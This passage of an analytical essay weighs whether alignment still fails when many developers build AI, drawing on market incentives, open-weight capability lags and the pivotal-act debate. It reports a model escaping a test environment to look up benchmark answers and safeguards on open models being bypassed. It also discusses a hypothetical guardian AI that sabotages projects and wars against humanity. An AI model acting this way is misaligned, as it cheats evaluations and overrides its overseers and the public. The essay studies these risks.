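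Other readers argued that developers may share learning algorithms but train on different examples, and that alignment may depend on the examples. Hubinger thought that later training of a sufficiently general system mostly tells it which task to perform, without changing whether it really tries to perform it. One of those readers still expected most systems to end up about equally aligned, but only because people will work to make them so. This is less reassuring because it depends on effort by every developer.

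So far Hubinger's prediction has been more accurate for techniques than for systems. Developers have widely adopted RLHF, but they have not settled for licensing one successful AI. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Hubinger could fairly reply that the prediction concerns a more advanced system than any of these, and that training costs may still drive most developers out.

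Developers also need to know how a method works before they can copy it. A company whose alignment method improves its products has a commercial reason to keep the method secret. If the method doesn't improve the products, the company can publish it without losing a commercial advantage, but its rivals have less reason to adopt it. Secrecy is not inevitable, since OpenAI published RLHF despite its commercial value, but it may become more tempting as more money is at stake.

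Copying can also spread mistakes. Hubinger expected many organisations to keep copying earlier practice even after somebody had shown that it had safety problems. If the first method only makes a system *look* aligned, every developer who copies it gets the same hidden fault. So the prediction answers the many-developers objection only if the first method works, which step 1 assumes for the sake of argument but nobody has yet shown.

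### What buyers pay for

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes much alignment work as *market-supplied safety*, meaning safety techniques that companies develop because they serve the companies' own short- and medium-term interests. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, quickly learned from users to produce racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this public failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic, which wanted products that would not embarrass them, to develop RLHF and Constitutional AI, a technique for training a model to follow written principles.

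Market-supplied safety can achieve a great deal. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in fifty years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. He chose rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer but which passengers hate. That his first choice was such a small improvement shows that the industry takes safety seriously.

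But a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, immediately and in public. Markets do much worse at preventing harm that takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or that falls on outsiders, as with polluted rivers. Nielsen expects much of the harm from superintelligent AI to resemble these cases. Dangerous abilities may stay hidden in models for a long time, and the damage may come from the combined progress of many developers, so that nobody can blame any one of them.

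Buyers of AI will pay for obedience and politeness because they notice when either is missing. A firm choosing a coding assistant has much less reason to pay extra for one that would refuse to help a stranger attack somebody else's computers. It might even prefer the less cautious assistant if the cautious one sometimes refuses legitimate security work.

Guest and colleagues give two further reasons why companies spend too little on preventing large disasters. First, a competitor that spends less on prevention can spend more on improving its product. Second, a developer can measure whether a new model answers more questions correctly, but it is much harder to measure whether a rare catastrophe has become less likely. Customers can't tell either, so it is difficult for a careful developer to charge more for being careful.

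Some developers may not want the protections at all, and reducing the alignment tax would not help much with them. In an earlier essay, Nielsen pointed out that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a simple, well-defined goal, while safe behaviour depends on which knowledge people consider acceptable and which they consider dangerous. Different groups disagree about this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has called for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the universe. Nielsen also doubts that armed forces will accept a model that withholds dangerous truths from them.

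Still, Nielsen's distinction between buyers and outsiders isn't perfectly sharp. Outsiders can sue, vote and talk to journalists, which gives the company a reason to avoid harming them. This pressure works best when the harm is visible and limited, because the company and the people who would hold it responsible must both survive the disaster.

### The dangerous valley

A partly successful alignment method can make matters worse. Guest and colleagues call this the *dangerous valley problem*. A developer keeps a very unreliable system off the market out of self-interest. Once the system is somewhat safer, the developer may gain by deploying it, even though the remaining risk is too high for everyone else.

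For example, suppose deploying a system earns its developer 1 unit, and a disaster would do 100 units of damage to society, of which the developer bears 10. If the chance of disaster is p, the developer's expected gain is 1 − 10p, so it deploys when p is below 10%. The expected gain for society as a whole is 1 − 100p, so deployment benefits society on average only when p is below 1%.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result if it deploys | Does it deploy? | Expected result for society |
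|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 − 2 = −1 | No | 0 |
| 5% | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| 0.5% | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | Yes | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Alignment work that cuts the system's risk from 20% to 5% creates an expected loss of 4 for society, because a developer will now deploy the system. Nobody deployed it when the risk was 20%, so it did no harm.

More alignment would take the system out of the valley, but the developer has too little incentive to provide it. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% saves society 4.5 in expected losses, but the developer receives only 0.45 of that. If the extra work costs 1, a self-interested developer will stop at 5%, even though society would gain 4.5 times the cost. The highest alignment tax the developer will voluntarily accept for this last and most important improvement is 0.45.

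The example assumes that the developer receives the whole benefit of deployment, which is probably too pessimistic. Let B be the total benefit and D the total cost of a disaster, and suppose the developer receives a share g of the benefit and bears a share s of the cost. The developer deploys when the risk is below gB/(sD), but deployment benefits society on balance only when the risk is below B/D. The valley lies between these two values and disappears when g equals s. If the developer gains 1 and customers gain 4, then B is 5, and society can accept any risk below 5%. Deployment at 5% now breaks even instead of losing 4. Guest and colleagues did not try to estimate what share of the benefits or risks falls on developers, so the valley may be narrower than my round numbers suggest, or much deeper if a disaster would cost far more than 100.

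Developers have a strong reason to want alignment when the danger is an AI that escapes everyone's control, because they would be victims too. The optimistic reply is strongest in this case. But the preceding argument still applies, because even a developer who would lose everything bears only a small part of what humanity would lose. Some people will also accept a 5% chance of ruin for a large enough prize, and a developer who does so here accepts it for everyone else as well.

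If an alignment method is good enough to satisfy developers but not good enough to protect everyone else, universal adoption can be harmful, and the danger grows with the number of developers. Suppose a company publishes a method that cuts each system's chance of causing a disaster from 20% to 5%, and ten developers who had been holding back now use it and deploy. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

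The calculation also assumes that developers judge their own risk correctly. Guest and colleagues note that a developer may enter the valley without knowing it, and with many developers, those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial if institutions deal with such problems. They suggest, for example, that regulators should be able to block deployments that are too risky for society.

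### Which safety practices have spread?

If this account is right, developers should readily copy training that makes their systems pleasant and useful, but be much slower to copy measures that mainly protect outsiders. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits, with one exception.

Even xAI, which presents Grok as less restrained than its rivals, uses RLHF and content filters. Nielsen (2026) treats Grok as a partial exception to the usual pattern because xAI tunes these techniques to set different limits. Musk may be aiming at customers who like an edgier product, or he may be willing to lose some customers to change social norms.

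The results became visible in January 2026, when users found that Grok would sexualise images of women and children. According to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had generated three million such images within days. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned the chatbot, and the European Union opened an investigation into X, the social network that includes it. Grok did this harm by obeying its users, and the victims' interests were given some weight only when governments stepped in.

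Developers have been slow to publish safety tests too. SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese models and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and with so many releases in under six years, many were probably minor variants that nobody would expect to have a separate report. The count therefore doesn't measure how safe the models are, but it does show that Chinese companies rarely publish evidence of safety, which matters to outsiders deciding whether to trust them.

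American companies have also been criticized. For its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked seven independent experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), but companies did badly on existential safety whether or not they released their weights. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) likewise describes the industry as failing to deal with existential threats. The theory that markets will supply safety would predict the worst results in this area, because everybody gets the benefit and no customer can check it. Krishan also describes companies reversing their bans on military use. Safety practices can therefore disappear after they have spread, presumably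 because keeping them has become expensive.

The exception is Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Kimi is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available AI can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek's rival open model, which was already available, scored 85.7%, so the cuts moved Kimi from above it to below it.

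Removing an ability is not quite the same as aligning a model, but it requires a similar sacrifice, and Moonshot made it largely for the benefit of strangers. This counts against the simple claim that no developer will. However, the sacrifice was fairly modest. The previous Kimi model had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.2-point improvement, or about a sixth. The released model also came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, which is closer to what most customers pay for.

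Moonshot had its own reasons to look responsible. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August its previous model had attracted scrutiny by escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot then gave a frank account of measuring and reducing the new model's hacking ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account unusual for a product launch, which suggests that the practice has not spread far. Moonshot still deserves credit for it, and its example shows that developers in different countries can adopt a burdensome precaution without waiting for an international agreement.

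Customers may also want the missing knowledge back. Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, made similar cuts to the training data for Evo 2, an AI trained on genomes. It left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, so Evo 2 performs very badly when users ask for viruses that infect humans. But gene therapy needs such viruses. Nielsen (2026) points out that this creates a strong economic reason to train the model further on the material Arc Institute left out, and that others can do so because the model is open. Here the alignment tax falls on honest users, who may undo the precaution for good purposes.

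Written principles are also spreading. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct, which will guide the development of its models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Anthropic had already used written principles to train its models, so this looks like the copying that Hubinger predicted.

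The draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of AI, which could be expensive. Customers pay for finished tasks, so a model that stops to let a person decide will sometimes lose business to one that carries on. But the draft is a plan for future models, and publishing a principle costs very little. Microsoft will pay the alignment tax only when a model gives up a profitable task because of that principle. Guest and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", work that companies do more to appear safe than to reduce risk. Nothing shows that Microsoft is doing this, but the test will be how its 2027 models behave when the rules conflict with completing a profitable task.

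Developers have also accepted costly delays when a government asked for them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what the model could do. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of concerns about cyberattacks. Ordinary buyers had little reason to ask for either restriction. Government pressure can therefore make companies accept part of the tax that the market would not, but the US government has less influence over developers in other countries, which step 3 is mostly about.

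Step 3 therefore looks weak for methods that make an AI obey its owner, because nearly every developer wants those and most already use some version of them. It looks strong for the more expensive work of protecting everyone else. Moonshot shows that some developers will do part of that work voluntarily, but the objection holds even if only a few won't, provided their systems are powerful enough to matter.

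## How soon do other developers and states reach the same capabilities?

A developer that refuses a costly alignment method endangers everyone else only if its systems are powerful. Step 2 of the objection, that they will be, is the best supported of the three empirical steps. The leading companies' nearest rivals are weeks or months behind them, and on most measurements the best open-weight models are less than a year behind.

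### Who else is building?

The leader's closest competitors are other American companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October 2026, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Earlier in the year, an eight-point gap corresponded to a lag of four to six months, so a three-point gap is perhaps two months. Step 2 would therefore be true even if nobody published another open-weight model.

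Chinese developers are the closest behind those in the United States. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Many customers use Chinese models despite the lag. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the five most-used models in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI systems, were all open-weight and came from five different Chinese companies. OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, since most people who use Claude don't use it there. But all five companies have customers, which gives them a reason to keep training models.

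States' progress is harder to measure because armed forces don't enter their models in public rankings. Nielsen expects military organisations such as DARPA to build AI models for biological design with few or no safeguards, whatever protections are technically possible, and thinks many companies will also have seemingly compelling reasons to do so. This prediction can't be tested with lag figures based on released models.

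### How capabilities spread

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them partly by copying ideas. Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others know it is worth attempting, and they can often reconstruct the method from papers and hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several laboratories had their own within months. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computation to train its version.

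Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or gossip. This helps the followers less than one might expect, because the leaders gain staff and ideas too. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and can read whatever their rivals publish.

Training on a rival's outputs favours the followers more clearly. A developer can collect answers from a stronger model and train its own model on them, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) this way, and about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of the skill of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A somewhat smaller model trained on its outputs solved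 72.6%, but a very small one solved only 28.9%. The essay tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

A thief who copied a leader's weights would need none of these methods. The lag would shrink to the time it took to copy the files and find enough chips to run them. Soares thinks laboratories are bad at keeping secrets from hackers. Published lag figures would not reflect a theft, because the thief would have no reason to enter the stolen model in a ranking.

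Finally, a capability gets cheaper after somebody first achieves it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs only on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Falling costs determine how soon many developers reach a capability, whereas a lag measures how long the second developer takes.

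### What slows the spread

Computing power is the main obstacle to catching up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, not for the final training of a product. So even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would have to run experiments to find out what works and then train a model for perhaps three months, while the rival moved further ahead.

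American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chipmakers are behind. Some companies get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power through the cloud. According to Epoch AI's April 2026 essay, the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but what happens after that is much less certain. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening.

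Leaders can also hold back their best models or sell them only to selected customers, which leaves rivals with fewer outputs to train on. And a developer that has caught up may decide not to publish its weights. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, was moving towards closed ones in the spring, although it said it would eventually offer open versions. A longer open-weight lag could therefore mean that followers have fallen behind, or only that they have stopped publishing their weights.

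The most serious threat to step 2 is that leaders will use their own AI systems to speed up their research. They have the best systems and the most chips to run them on, so they could widen their lead even if nothing else changed. In April the essay judged the gains from this to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. This is a stronger reason to doubt step 2 than older obstacles such as a tenfold shortage of computing power, which has set followers back only months.

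### How long is the lag?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

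The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. At launch, the other major open-weight releases that Raschka lists were between 71 days behind (Meta's Llama 3.1, in 2024) and 175 days behind (Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, 2026).

Epoch AI's method smooths out these jumps by averaging over many days. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from different data, the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed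 models double that length about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

For the many-developers objection, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the lag in general ability. Cybersecurity is the best-measured example. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

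AISI's own cybersecurity tests in July 2026 found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the time, matched closed models released four months earlier. It was almost seven months behind in longer exercises, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched a closed model Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights became public. So AISI saw the gap in cybersecurity narrow and then hold roughly steady, while Epoch AI saw the gap in general ability widen a little. Neither change is large enough to support a confident forecast.

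In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived, and that anyone could download one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview. But the timing they report agrees fairly well with the independent figures.

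### Why the true gap may be larger

All these methods compare *released* models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead is three months longer than the published figure. Raschka and Epoch AI mention this problem, and Mythos Preview shows that companies sometimes keep their strongest systems from the public.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models work harder at raising their scores on the public tests. Epoch AI's staff also gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs. The leading closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding, and the open-weight models struggled even with that.

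Epoch AI also defines catching up generously. It counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model beats it in at least 5% of the simulated re-runs used to allow for uncertainty. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag from four months to six.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the field is moving fast. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, yet still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. However, AISI thinks it probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them, so the gap may be slightly smaller than it measured.

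Adding six months for unreleased models to the longest of these open-weight estimates, ten months, gives a lag of 16 months. That is still short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or replace old software. It may be long enough to keep the leader well ahead, which could matter if the leader can use its advantage to protect others, but it doesn't make the follower's system any safer. If the leader's model could do grave harm without alignment in January of one year, a follower's equally capable unaligned model could do so in May of the next.

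### Safeguards do not travel with the weights

A developer can align a model carefully, but if the weights are open, someone else can undo that work. The discussion so far assumes that each developer alone determines whether its system is aligned, which doesn't hold for open-weight models.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, filter dangerous requests, ban users, fix safeguards that fail, and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these powers once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run a private copy. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often reverse easily.

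In 2023 a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. According to Nielsen, the group concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the means of making biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were.

In 2026, some open-weight models had few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous cybersecurity and biology tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers easily bypassed the refusals. In simulated tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked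 against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, though AISI's experience with other open models was similar.

Developers can try to make a model resist such changes by never training it on the dangerous material, as Moonshot did with Kimi and Arc Institute did with Evo 2. This should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove the refusal, but it is unclear how much harder. Arc Institute warned that further training might defeat the precaution, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that people could do this quickly and easily. Even though Moonshot left out some hacking material, Kimi matched Anthropic's June model in AISI's exercises. AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

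Nielsen's deeper reason for pessimism is that the same knowledge has good and bad uses, as with knowledge of the viruses used in gene therapy. If so, a developer that leaves out the dangerous knowledge also makes the model worse at something valuable.

A model stripped of its safeguards may still do exactly what its new owner wants, which is alignment in the narrow sense. But the original developer's good intentions no longer protect anyone. So for open-weight models, step 3 depends on everyone with the skill and money to modify a copy, as well as on the companies that train them.

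### How small risks add up

Even if every other developer is fairly careful, small risks accumulate. Suppose that the leader's system is perfectly safe and that ten other developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. (The 1% is an invented figure, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.) The chance that all ten get through one year safely is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. Ten years give each of the ten developers ten chances to fail, a hundred in all, and the chance of at least one disaster is:

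1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If every developer halved its yearly risk to 0.5%, the ten-year total would still be about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). To bring that total below 1%, each developer would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the original figure.

If the leader had been as risky as the others, there would have been eleven risky developers and a ten-year chance of disaster of about 67%. Perfectly aligning the leader's system lowers that to 63%. The lag makes even less difference. If the other ten begin four months after the leader, they have slightly less time to fail, and the chance of disaster falls from 63% to 62%. A delay is valuable only if people use it to reduce the risks that come afterwards.

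These results assume that the developers' failures are independent, that the risk stays constant, and that nobody contains a failure once it starts. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of at least one disaster in ten years |
|---|---|
| No change | 63% |
| Twenty other developers instead of ten | 87% |
| In any year, all ten fail together or none does | 10% |
| An even chance that every developer's yearly risk is 2% or that it is zero | 43% |
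| Each developer's risk halves every year | 18% |
| Each developer's risk rises by one percentage point every year | Over 99% |
| Others contain nine failures out of ten | 10% |

Failures are probably not independent if many developers copy the same method, since they would also copy its hidden faults. Shared faults make it more likely that nothing goes wrong in a given decade, but when something does, ten systems fail at once. The expected number of failures is one per decade either way. Shared faults are therefore preferable to independent ones only if the first disaster would be so bad that later ones hardly matter.

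Not knowing whether systems of this kind are dangerous has a similar effect, because the developers are then all safe or all risky together. The average risk in the fourth row of the table is still 1% a year, but the total falls to 43% because there is no danger in half of the cases. Multiplying a best guess across many developers and years, as the basic example does, overstates the total if the guess might be wrong for all of them in the same way.

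Whether the risk rises or falls over time matters most. Developers learn from accidents and near misses, which should lower the risk. But they also build more capable systems every year, and the falling cost of a given capability brings in new developers, who may be less careful than the first ten. Großmann makes the related point in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026) that even rare failures of a single system can add up to a substantial risk at a large enough scale. So a developer whose system almost never fails in testing may still be one of the risky ten once millions of people use it.

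Containing nine out of ten failures reduces the total risk as much as making all ten developers ten times safer, and it doesn't require any of them to cooperate.

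## Could the first aligned AI stop the unaligned ones?

Some people expect the first aligned AI to stop other developers from building dangerous systems at all, which would be the most thorough way to contain those developers' failures. The idea has serious defenders, although the commenter under Soares's note dismissed it as a fairy tale. If the defenders are right, step 2 of the objection is false, because nobody else will get to build a system of similar power.

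### A single decisive act

The best-known case for it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be too, and that later ones will need less and less computing power. He argues that an agreement among the strongest developers to hold back would only postpone the danger, unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. A safe but weak AI would not help either, in his view, because, like a sponge, it could not prevent a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

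Yudkowsky concludes that whoever has the first such system must use it for a *pivotal act*, a decisive action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train most AI systems. He does not recommend this, but chose it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He also thinks that no weak pivotal act exists. An AI that is safe because it can't do much also can't stop every other project on Earth, and if the job were easy, people could do it today without AI. So the system has to be capable of killing everyone but reliably not do it.

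Yudkowsky therefore accepts the many-developers objection and responds by requiring far more of alignment. A company that can make a chatbot obey its users has made little progress toward this standard. Yudkowsky also does not think researchers are on course to meet it in time, so people who use his plan to justify capabilities work cannot claim his support.

A pivotal act requires what Bostrom's 2014 book called a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority, in technology and otherwise, to take over the world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already described how an agency with a decisive lead in AI could become a *singleton* by preventing others from catching up. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy. It need not be a tyranny. It could be a democratic world republic, or a machine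 that enforced a few security rules and that people hardly noticed. But if a singleton turned bad, there would be nobody outside to invade it, take in its refugees or set it a better example, and good enough surveillance might keep it in power forever.

For the first aligned AI to prevent every dangerous successor, four conditions must hold. Its owner must be far enough ahead to act before anyone else can. The system must be able to act in every country, including those that resist. The owner must be willing to order it to stop other projects. And the ban on those projects must last, since a single one that escapes it decades later could produce a dangerous AI. If the enforcer has a 1% chance each year of missing such a project, the chance that it misses at least one in fifty years is about 40%.

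### The guardian dilemma

A system that can act everywhere is hard to make safe. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight points out that many of the usual ways to make an AI safe also make it bad at stopping unaligned AIs. If its makers limit its abilities, an unrestricted rival will outwit it. If it only carries out orders, it will lose to a rival that pursues its own goals. If it only answers questions, it couldn't beat such a rival even at StarCraft, a fast-moving video game. An AI confined to a sealed computer can't stop another from stealing nuclear launch codes.

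To stop unaligned AIs effectively, an aligned AI would need to control weapons, monitor all living things, and be allowed to release a cure for an artificial plague without waiting for approval. Those powers would also make a mistake in its alignment most dangerous. Its makers could try other precautions, such as having a weaker AI supervise it or making its reasoning clear enough for people to check. But if these precautions made it slower or less well informed, a later AI without them could still defeat it.

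The dilemma is most severe when two finished systems fight each other and the fight lasts minutes. It is less severe before the rival exists, because training a leading model takes months and a great many chips, and an AI that only answers questions might tell human inspectors where to look for the chips. But people would have to carry out the inspections in every country, so this kind of guardian works only where governments already cooperate.

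In dynomight's view, the builder of a powerful guardian has three options, one of which is to order it to stop everyone else from building new AIs by whatever means necessary. This could work, but the guardian would have to use force against people who have not yet hurt anybody and mostly think they are being careful. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagined an AI with a good conscience that correctly decides to sabotage unsafe projects, although most of the public doesn't believe in the danger. Furious people unite to shut it down. The AI knows that they may go extinct if it loses, so it fights a war against humanity and wins. If it had respected their wishes, it would have failed as a guardian.

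Another way out is to hope that making an AI safe doesn't make it less capable. The safe AIs are a subset of all possible AIs, so the most capable safe one can at best equal the most capable one overall, and only if the alignment tax is zero at the highest level of capability. Developers have found that obedience carries little tax and can even be profitable, but a guardian has to protect outsiders, and the tax has been hardest to avoid for that kind of safety. More resources could make up for some tax. A guardian that gets half as much out of each chip as its rival but has ten times as many chips may still be ahead.

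The remaining hope is that the guardian, having come first, is so far ahead that no other AI can ever catch up.

### Is a lead of a few months enough?

The first aligned AI seems unlikely to be able to stop the unaligned ones, because the leading company is perhaps two months ahead of its nearest rival and about four months ahead of the best open-weight models. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, Christiano argued that a decisive advantage depends on a fast and unexpected jump in capabilities. If a project with a budget of $1 billion became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm would be to seize theirs.

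Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, finds it more plausible that a leader could pull away, even if AI improves gradually and many projects take part. A lead of 3 years might be enough if AI makes technological progress 10 times faster, or 0.3 years if it makes progress 100 times faster, particularly if the leader keeps its discoveries secret. Either lead amounts to about thirty years of progress at the ordinary pace. The table applies the same arithmetic to the leads that developers seem to have now.

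| Lead | Ordinary progress it represents if AI speeds progress up 10 times | If 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (nearest rival) | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| 4 months (best open-weight model) | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| 16 months (highest estimate, allowing for unreleased models) | 13 years | 133 years |

So even in the fastest case Kokotajlo considers, a two-month lead falls short of thirty years, which would take a speed-up of about 180 times. The argument also fails if secrets leak ten times faster than before, which could well happen when rivals can use AI to steal them.

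Rapid self-improvement would change the arithmetic. Suppose an AI begins to redesign itself and doubles its ability every month, and a rival begins the same process two months later. The leader is always four times as capable as the rival, which may or may not be decisive. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is:

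1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 months

The leader would then reach the physical limits just as the rival was starting. In practice, progress would slow sooner because the AI would have to wait for experiments and new chips, but a two-month lead could still become enormous.

Nobody knows whether self-improvement will be like this. Mateusz notes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that we are uncertain what conditions it requires and what its limits are. A reader of Herd's post distinguished a weak form, in which AIs do research and help plan the training of their successors, from a strong form, in which they directly edit their own weights to become more intelligent. The weak form still needs a large cluster of chips, which is hard to hide. The reader expected at least two or three years of roughly human-level AI before the strong form arrived.

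Fast self-improvement would also make the guardian harder to trust. Its makers would have to check that each new version was still aligned, all within their two-month lead. Faster improvement would give the guardian a better chance of stopping everyone else but leave its makers less time for these checks.

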